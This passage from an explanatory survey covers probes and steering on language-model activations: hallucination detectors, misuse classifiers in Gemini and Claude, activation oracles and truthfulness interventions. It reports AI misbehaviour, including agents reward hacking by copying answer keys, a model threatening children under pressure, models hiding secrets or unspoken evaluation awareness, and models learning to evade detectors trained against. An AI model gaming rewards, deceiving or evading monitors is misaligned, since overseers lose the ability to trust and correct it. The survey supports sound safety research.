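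Marks and Tegmark had found much better transfer, from comparisons of numbers to Spanish translations. But they used short statements they had written themselves, while Orgad and colleagues tested answers the models had produced freely.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, only a few of them false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes, so a user can see which names, dates or citations are doubtful.

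To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the names, dates and citations in each answer and check them with a web search. They then trained a linear probe near the end of the network. A label covers a whole phrase, but in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The training therefore minimises

(1 − ω) · (error over all tokens) + ω · (error of the highest-scoring token in each phrase)

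and gradually raises ω from 0 to 1. Early in training, the probe learns from every token. Later, one high-scoring token is enough to flag an invented phrase, while every token in a genuine phrase must score low.

A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. It is more accurate, but it can change what the model writes, so it is no longer purely a probe. An extra penalty in training kept this change small. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

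| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions came from datasets the researchers had not used in training, so the probes transfer to some extent. Probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on trivia compared with probes trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia and tested on long answers lost about 0.10.

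At a false-positive rate of 10%, the version with adapters caught 72% of the invented items in long factual answers. If an answer contains 60 names and dates, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven of the ten and five of the 50 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried making the model say "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

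Errors in the labels limit what these figures can show. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

The probes also worked on text by other models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Here the probe reads one model's activations as it processes text written by another. It can't directly measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, so it probably responds in part to whether the fact is familiar to the reading model. This makes it more like a fact-checker limited to the reading model's knowledge. A lie detector could not work this way on another model's text unless the text contained evidence of the lie.

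### Whether the model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool from bottom-up research, to look for the source of such familiarity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In each category, they scored each direction by the share of known items on which it was active minus the share of unknown items. They kept the direction whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, and did the reverse to find a direction for unknown items. The "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" one on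 the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

Changing the activations showed that the model uses these directions. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar items. When they added the "known" direction to a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, the model made up an answer instead of declining. Adding the "unknown" direction also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the network, which need that attention to look up facts about it. Some hallucinations may therefore begin when a model misclassifies an unfamiliar name as familiar.

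A model that recognises a name can still give a wrong answer. If it credits a real researcher with someone else's paper, both names are familiar and only the link between them is false. Obeso and colleagues say their probes may miss such errors. Ferrando and colleagues also found a more general direction, active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, that predicted wrong answers before the model began to write, but with an AUROC of only 0.73.

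### Probes compared with the model's own confidence

Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods in a benchmark of 16 detectors and 17 datasets. The table gives average AUROCs on question answering. "Stated confidence" is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. "Probability of 'False'" is the probability the model assigns to the word "False" when asked whether its answer is true. The correctness probe uses Azaria and Mitchell's design.

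| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Probability of "False" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Correctness probe | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

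Stated confidence was a weak signal on all four models. The probability of "False" did better, and on Qwen3 14B it matched the correctness probe without training. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same dataset. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that the probe would do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Semantic entropy did much worse on the benchmark than in the original study. The benchmark used five answers per question instead of ten, and some of its questions were multiple choice, so the figures are not directly comparable. Oddly, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy beat semantic entropy itself by 0.18 on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe may average out the noise in estimates from five answers, or it may have picked up something else that correlates with wrong answers.

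The ranking also changed with the task. The correctness probe reached 0.86 to 0.93 when models had to choose and call software tools, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The probes' remaining advantage was that they gave a signal before the model produced a token. The largest model tested in any of these studies had 70 billion parameters, so none of the probes has been shown to work on the strongest current models.

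### Using probes to reduce hallucination

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct itself. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspected hallucination. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores.

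The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from repairing claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which apparently made it more careful afterwards. The trained model made only slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. The original model hallucinated about 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so roughly half of the effect did not require the new training.

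The probes still caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, but handled the remaining 42% badly.

This experiment also compared the probes with Gemma's own judgement. For each hallucination, the untrained model wrote 256 possible responses, and the best was chosen either by the probes or by the model itself, which graded responses from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that was missing from its grades.

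Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web searches. But the same Gemini model supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so a mistake it consistently makes could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, as Cundy and Gleave found with lie detectors. To make evasion harder, the researchers computed the rewards from the activations of the original model, which stayed unchanged during training. They found no sign of evasion but did not rule it out with longer training.

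### Confident errors

If a model has learned a false citation and repeats it every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. It will not catch consistent lies either. A probe trained on correctness might do better, but only if something in the activations distinguishes the false citation from true ones. If the model has stored both in the same way, only an outside check can find the error.

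Orgad and colleagues measured part of this difficulty by asking models each trivia question 30 times. Their probes recognised questions that produced many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67.

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt without changing the meaning of the question. They report that models gave a wrong answer with high certainty in 9–43% of cases.

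Hallucinations that contradict a model's knowledge need not be lies, though Simhi and colleagues call them "dishonest". A person can know a coworker's name and still confidently say the wrong one. Similarly, even if a model answers another version of the question correctly, it may not have believed its wrong answer was false when it gave it.

Orgad and colleagues found that activations can help with some errors of this kind. Using a probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on confident errors. Probes trained specifically on these errors improved on the general methods by only 1–5%.

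## Detecting other unwanted behaviour

To test a lie detector, researchers have to work out what the model believes. Other unwanted behaviour is often easier to label, because people can see in the text that a user asked for help with a cyberattack or that an agent copied an answer key. Researchers have trained probes for several such behaviours, and Google and Anthropic have run some of these probes on real traffic.

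### Immorality and power

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used linear artificial tomography to find directions for morality and power. They used descriptions of right and wrong behaviour for morality, and scenarios ranked by how much coercive, economic, political or other power someone has for power. These directions tracked how the model judged a situation. Directions found from contrasting instructions, as for honesty, better tracked whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally or seek power.

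In the demonstration, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored is given a scenario in which it must bring $10,000 to an organisation, has a gun, and sees a group of children. Its first answer is that it would call the police and would not use the gun on the children. When the user adds that it will be killed if it fails, its answer changes to threatening the children and shooting them if they refuse to pay. The immorality and power indicators both light up on this second answer.

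However, the immorality indicator also lights up on the words "use the gun" in the first answer, where the model is refusing to use it. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts, and concede that the indicator may not reliably track intent. A simple keyword filter would make the same mistake. One remedy is to train on harmless examples that look harmful.

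### Harmful requests in production

Kramár and colleagues included such examples when they trained probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Security experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The probe the researchers chose for further study still flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that judged the text, flagged 14.1%.

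The chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network and applies attention pooling within every window of ten neighbouring tokens. The prompt's score is the highest window score. The table compares this design with others. The long prompts contain large amounts of code and are often close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
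|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Highest single token, 20 attention heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging dilutes the harmful part of a text, and a single odd token can cause a false alarm. Both problems occur in shorter texts too, but they are much worse at a million tokens. The windows avoid both, even though the researchers trained this probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

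The main advantage of probes is that they are cheap to run, because Gemini already computes the activations when it answers a request. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the text. Their cascade, which passes only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. Google drew on these results when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. None of the classifiers is secure against determined users, and all of them missed some deliberately disguised requests.

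Anthropic built a similar system to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations in every layer while the model writes its answer. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

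Judging an answer before it is finished makes the probe harder to train, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, to get z(t), and minimising

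Σ w(t) · error(t), where w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here error(t) is the usual logistic-regression loss at token t, and the second sum runs over all token positions j. If z is −4 at one position in the opening and 3 at one position in the harmful part, their weights are about 0.1% and 99.9%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. But if z is 3 at any position in a harmless exchange, that mistake dominates the loss. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm stops the answer.

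In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the Haiku classifier 0.45. During a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. These figures don't give the false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get dangerous information.

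The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that used a language model to check every exchange. It was also harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of trying.

Combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attempts to get past the safeguards than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores on these attempts also agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so the second check was still useful.

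Anthropic could train this probe on labels from a text classifier, which is not possible for lies that leave no trace in the text.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key, exploiting a bug or manipulating the grader. Reinforcement learning can strengthen such behaviour, because successful cheating earns the same reward as honest work. The probes in *Telling FIBS* could detect an agent's hidden side task when the agent was asked about it afterwards. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that look for cheating directly.

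Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Typical signs were the model recognising that it was in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem itself. These signs differ in seriousness, since a model that notices a test may still do the task honestly. The rate therefore depends heavily on how much evidence is required to label an attempt as reward hacking.

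When hacks are common, the important measure of a detector is how often it flags honest attempts. If 96% of attempts are hacks, a detector that flags every attempt is still right in 96% of its alarms.

Goodfire found the signal by computing a difference of means from simple artificial examples of code. According to the company, its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning. The probes also make it practical to monitor far more activity. Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read and very expensive for a second language model to judge.

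Goodfire bases its claim that models "know" they are cheating partly on the kinds of text that activate this direction. It searched internet text for the passages that activate the direction most strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test, and another describes a machine-learning system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure.

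That is weaker than the model knowing that it is cheating. In these passages the model is reading about cheating by others, so the direction can be active when the model itself isn't cheating. It might also be active when an agent writes "I could hard-code the expected output, but that would be cheating", just as a refusal to use the gun activated the immorality indicator. To show that the model recognises its own action as cheating, researchers could have it copy the same solution once when the rules forbid it and once when they allow it. If the score stays the same, the probe is detecting copying, whether or not it is cheating. The probes for leaked secrets failed a similar test.

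An alarm could be useful even if the model doesn't know that it is cheating. Goodfire suggests that developers could pause the attempt or look for a fault in the task that makes it impossible to solve honestly. Neither response rewards the model for a low probe score, so the model has less reason to learn to evade the probe than if it were trained against it.

### Drift towards a trait

Some unwanted behaviour develops gradually. A model may become more sycophantic over a long conversation, agreeing with the user because the user seems to want it to, even though no single reply is clearly wrong. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from a written description of a trait and computes the vector as the difference in means between two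 contrasting groups. This makes it easy to produce a monitor for a new trait. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality.

To measure drift, a developer can compare the activations in recent replies with those at the start:

drift = v · (mean recent activation − mean starting activation)

Suppose v is a sycophancy vector of length 1, and the average score rises from 0.4 to 1.9 after the user objects to criticism, a drift of 1.5. If the conversation has also moved from a spreadsheet to the user's poetry, the change of subject may account for part of the rise. Running the same conversation without the objections would show how much. Researchers can also measure drift between two versions of a model by comparing average scores on the same prompts before and after further training.

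### Describing activations in words

To build a probe, a developer has to know which trait or behaviour to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys methods that instead express the content of an activation in words. One of them, the logit lens, converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. This might show that "cat" is already a likely output halfway through the model's computation.

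An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes its activation h at each placeholder to

h + |h| · v / |v|

where v is the activation under study and the bars denote length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have a comparable effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task:

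- answering questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it asks for, from activations recorded in the conversation;
- answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones.

The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can create examples from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

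The oracles could then find secrets in models that other researchers had trained to hide them, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. It matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three tests with secrets.

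A later paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, builds on the idea with a system that has to compress the activations into a short list of concepts before it answers. A reader can inspect this list. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, extended oracles to much larger models in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (August 2026).

### Why oracles are hard to trust

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released Qwen3 oracles on new tasks. A language-model judge rated 49% of 77 answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. Others were specific but wrong. For example, when the model was counting ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle mentioned arranging the letters in "BANANA".

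An oracle's correct answers can also mislead, because much of its training consists of predicting nearby text. It may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. If the model has just written about modular arithmetic, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may have recovered only the topic, which a text monitor could identify without access to activations.

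To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model problems both with and without a necessary fact, such as a swimming pool's dimensions. They took 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict in both cases for 53 of the phrases and never identified what was missing. The oracle may have failed to extract the information, or the activations at those words may not have contained it. A probe trained on the same activations could help to distinguish these explanations.

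The text alone could not explain the oracle's success on one test. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change, even though the model's text hardly changed and a language model reading it did not detect any difference.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), again including Nanda, partly revised the criticism in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They found that Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question, so their answers hide information that the probabilities contain. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. This bias can't explain all the earlier failures, since Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

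Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracles' training. They had a language model split a model's reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. These questions, activations from five layers and other changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague but still hallucinated often.

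### Checking a description

Suppose an oracle reports that a model suspects it is being tested. A first check is to give a language model the same question and the visible text, but not the activations. If that model gives the same answer, the oracle's answer is no evidence of a hidden thought. The oracle should also be tested without activations, because its answer may come from its own training. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics censored in China, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

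Asking the oracle several times also helps. On the secret-word task, a single answer from the oracle was right 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19% of the cases, and 94% of those were right. As with semantic entropy, agreement cannot expose an error that the oracle makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, it repeatedly gave "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369.

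Researchers can also check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together for this purpose. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If deleting the sentence about suspecting a test makes the reconstruction worse, that sentence carried information about the activation. Its plain meaning could still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward accurate descriptions.

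Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the growth of such unspoken reasoning as one reason Anthropic is working more on monitoring activations. But a description can pass all these checks even if what it names had no effect on the model's behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model behaves differently.

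## Changing activations to make answers more truthful

If a direction represents truth, pushing a model's activations along it should make the model's answers more truthful. Li and colleagues tried this in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, whose activations seemed to contain more truth than its answers did. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe that guesses is right half the time, while a model that makes up an answer is usually wrong. But the gap gave them a reason to try to improve the answers without retraining the model.

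### Shifting a few attention heads

Their method, inference-time intervention, changes the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. It has five steps.

1. Train a probe on every attention head. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this takes 1,024 probes. Each learns to separate true answers from false ones using the 128 numbers that its head computes at the last token.
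2. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on answers held back from training. Many probes do no better than chance.
3. Keep the top K heads. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48.
4. For each of these heads, find a truthful direction θ of length 1, normally from the difference between its mean outputs for true and false answers. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
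5. While the model writes, add α · σ · θ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where α sets the strength.

With this change, the attention part of a layer adds the following vector to the residual stream:

Σ Q(i) · [ x(i) + α · σ(i) · θ(i) ]

The sum runs over the heads i in the layer, x(i) is head i's normal output, and Q(i) is the matrix that converts this output into a residual stream vector. θ(i) is zero for heads outside the top K.

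Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with θ = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 0.1 and α = 15. The shift is 15 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). An output of (0.5, −1.0) becomes (1.4, 0.2), and its score along θ rises from −0.5 to 1.0. A shift of 15 standard deviations is very large for one head, but the method shifts fewer than 5% of the heads. Because the shift is the same for every token and every question, a developer can store it permanently in the model, which then runs about as fast as before.

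### What the shift did to the answers

When a model writes its own answers to TruthfulQA, the main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This stops a model from getting full marks by always replying "I have no comment", which counts as true. Two specially trained versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. The shares of informative answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

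| Model | True | Informative | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, shifted | 45.1% | 94% | 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, shifted | 66.6% | 98% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, shifted | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. Shifting the activations doubled Alpaca's score, and its answers remained informative. Vicuna gave more true answers than Alpaca, but its share of uninformative answers rose from about 7% to 16%. In tests on LLaMA-7B, the main score rose and then fell as the shift got stronger, with the model increasingly declining to comment.

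The gains were much smaller when the researchers scored the models by which of several listed answers they assigned the highest probability. Alpaca's accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9% and Vicuna's from 33.3% to 38.9%, so both still preferred a false answer on most questions. The intervention evidently changed what the models wrote more than how they ranked the listed answers.

A direction found on TruthfulQA might capture only something specific to that test, so Li and colleagues applied the same shift, unchanged, to LLaMA-7B on three other sets of questions. Accuracy at picking the right answer rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. Some of the effect carried over, but the gains were far smaller than the doubling of Alpaca's score would suggest. All of these models date from 2023.

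### The choice of direction and heads

The same experiments compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at the strength that suited it best.

| Direction added | Main score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The random direction hardly helped, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the model. Adding the probe's weights, the natural choice for telling true answers from false ones, achieved only about a third as much as adding the difference of means. This agrees with later results on other models, in which logistic regression classified well but steered poorly. The difference of means also altered predictions on ordinary web text more than the other directions did, so part of its advantage may be that the model tolerated a stronger push in that direction.

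Choosing the heads mattered too. When the researchers shifted every head, the best main score was 35.4%. They also tried choosing which individual numbers to shift within the heads' outputs by the size of their probe weights. With this method, 55.3% of the answers were true, more than with the standard method, but so many were uninformative that the main score was only 39.2%.

### From one pair of words to hundreds of questions

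Other methods of the same period add a direction straight to the residual stream. The simplest is activation addition, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

h′ = h + c · [ h("Love") − h("Hate") ]

The method records the activations for two prompts at a chosen layer, multiplies their difference by a strength c, and adds the result only at the start of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model called the other person beautiful. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt got GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to mention weddings in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% normally.

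Turner and colleagues tested topics, sentiment and toxicity, but not truth. A single pair may be enough to change the subject, but it also contains every other difference between the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same question with two possible answers. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, such as hallucination, and the other ends with the alternative. The steering vector is

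v = the average over all pairs of [ h(behaviour) − h(alternative) ]

with both activations taken at the answer letter. Within a single pair, the most obvious difference is between "A" and "B". Over many pairs this cancels out, provided that each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. The method then adds a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

Llama 2 13B Chat normally gave the hallucinated answer an average probability of 54% on 50 new questions. Adding the hallucination vector raised this to 78%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 42%. GPT-4 also rated hallucination in the smaller 7B model's free-text answers on a ten-point scale, and subtracting the vector reduced the average rating from 3.28 to 2.60.

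In the first of these tests, making the model hallucinate more was about twice as easy as making it hallucinate less. Adding a vector can make a model more likely to invent things, but it can't teach the model facts it never learned. Scores on TruthfulQA may depend less on which facts the model is missing than on how often it repeats what people say. Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting a vector for sycophancy slightly improved those scores.

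### Adding, amplifying and removing

Zou and colleagues describe three ways to use a concept's vector. The table shows the result of applying each one to two activations. Here v = (1, 0), so the first number in each activation shows how much of the concept is present.

| Operation | Formula | (0.5, 2) becomes | (−0.5, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h + v | (1.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Amplify by sign | h + sign(h · v) · v | (1.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |
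| Project out | h − [ (h · v) / (v · v) ] · v | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Adding the direction shifts every activation the same way, so it is the obvious choice for making a model more honest. Amplifying it strengthens whatever tendency is already there, so a model that was already likely to lie would become more likely to. Projecting it out removes the difference between the two activations. This can't make a model honest, but it can show whether the model relies on the direction for a task, because its performance should drop if it does.

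In a short demonstration, Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, and it correctly said that the world's highest mountain is in the Himalayas. When they subtracted the honesty vector, it said the mountain was in the United States. When they told the model to lie but added the vector, it still gave the right answer.

### Vectors that depend on the question

A fixed vector of this kind, which Zou and colleagues call a reading vector, changes the activations in the same way for every question. They compute their contrast vector separately for each input. The model processes the question once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two activations is the vector to add. If the method changes several layers, it has to start with the earliest and recompute the difference at each later one, because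 every change affects the layers that follow. Using contrast vectors takes more than three times the usual computation.

To avoid that cost, they also train the effect into the model with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). This attaches small adapters to the attention weights and leaves the original weights alone. For each training example, let h be the original model's activation and c the contrast vector. Training adjusts the adapters to minimise the distance between the adapted model's activation and

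h + α · c

at the tokens of the reply. The finished model behaves as if someone were adding the contrast vector, without having to compute it. The training examples were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so the adapters could not learn the answers to TruthfulQA.

The table shows how often two LLaMA-2-Chat models gave the highest probability to the true answer on TruthfulQA.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
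|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition, adapted | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Tailoring the vector to the question clearly helped. With the contrast vector, the 13B model came close to GPT-4, a far larger model. Zou and colleagues again take the gains as evidence of dishonesty, but TruthfulQA scores would rise whether the model had stopped lying or stopped imitating popular misconceptions.

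### Testing honesty instead of accuracy

The MASK benchmark comes closer to measuring honesty because it compares a model's statements with its beliefs instead of with the facts. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that give the model a reason to make a false statement, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. They establish the model's belief by asking about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they ask two further questions about related details. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

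Suppose a prompt asks for a press release that makes poverty look low, and the relevant fact is that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020.

| Neutral answer | Figure in the press release | Marked for accuracy | Marked by MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Right | Honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | Wrong | Lie |
| 15% | 15% | Wrong | Honest |
| 15% | 11.4% | Right | Lie |
| 11.4% | None | No answer | Evasive, not a lie |

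A model that learns more facts will do better on TruthfulQA without becoming more honest. MASK compares the answers a model gives under pressure with those it gives to neutral questions. New knowledge changes both sets of answers, so it gives no direct advantage.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated labels on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statements had been true, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. The labels are reasonable but far from perfect, and the doubts about whether a model playing a role is really lying also apply here.

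The score is 1 − P(lie), so it counts evasive answers as not lying. A steered model could improve its score by becoming vague, much as a model could improve its truthfulness on TruthfulQA by refusing to comment.

MASK also measures only one kind of dishonesty. *Lies We Can See* (2026) calls MASK a "comparatively pure measure" of resistance to deception under pressure, and compares 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high MASK scores but won about as often as the average model, so they could still deceive other players.

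### Early results on MASK

Ren and colleagues tried LoRRA on their own benchmark, where it raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. Instructing the models to be honest worked better than LoRRA on the smaller model but worse on the larger one, and neither method came close to eliminating lies.

In December 2025, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, showed that the results depend on how the push is spread across layers. They give layer ℓ the strength

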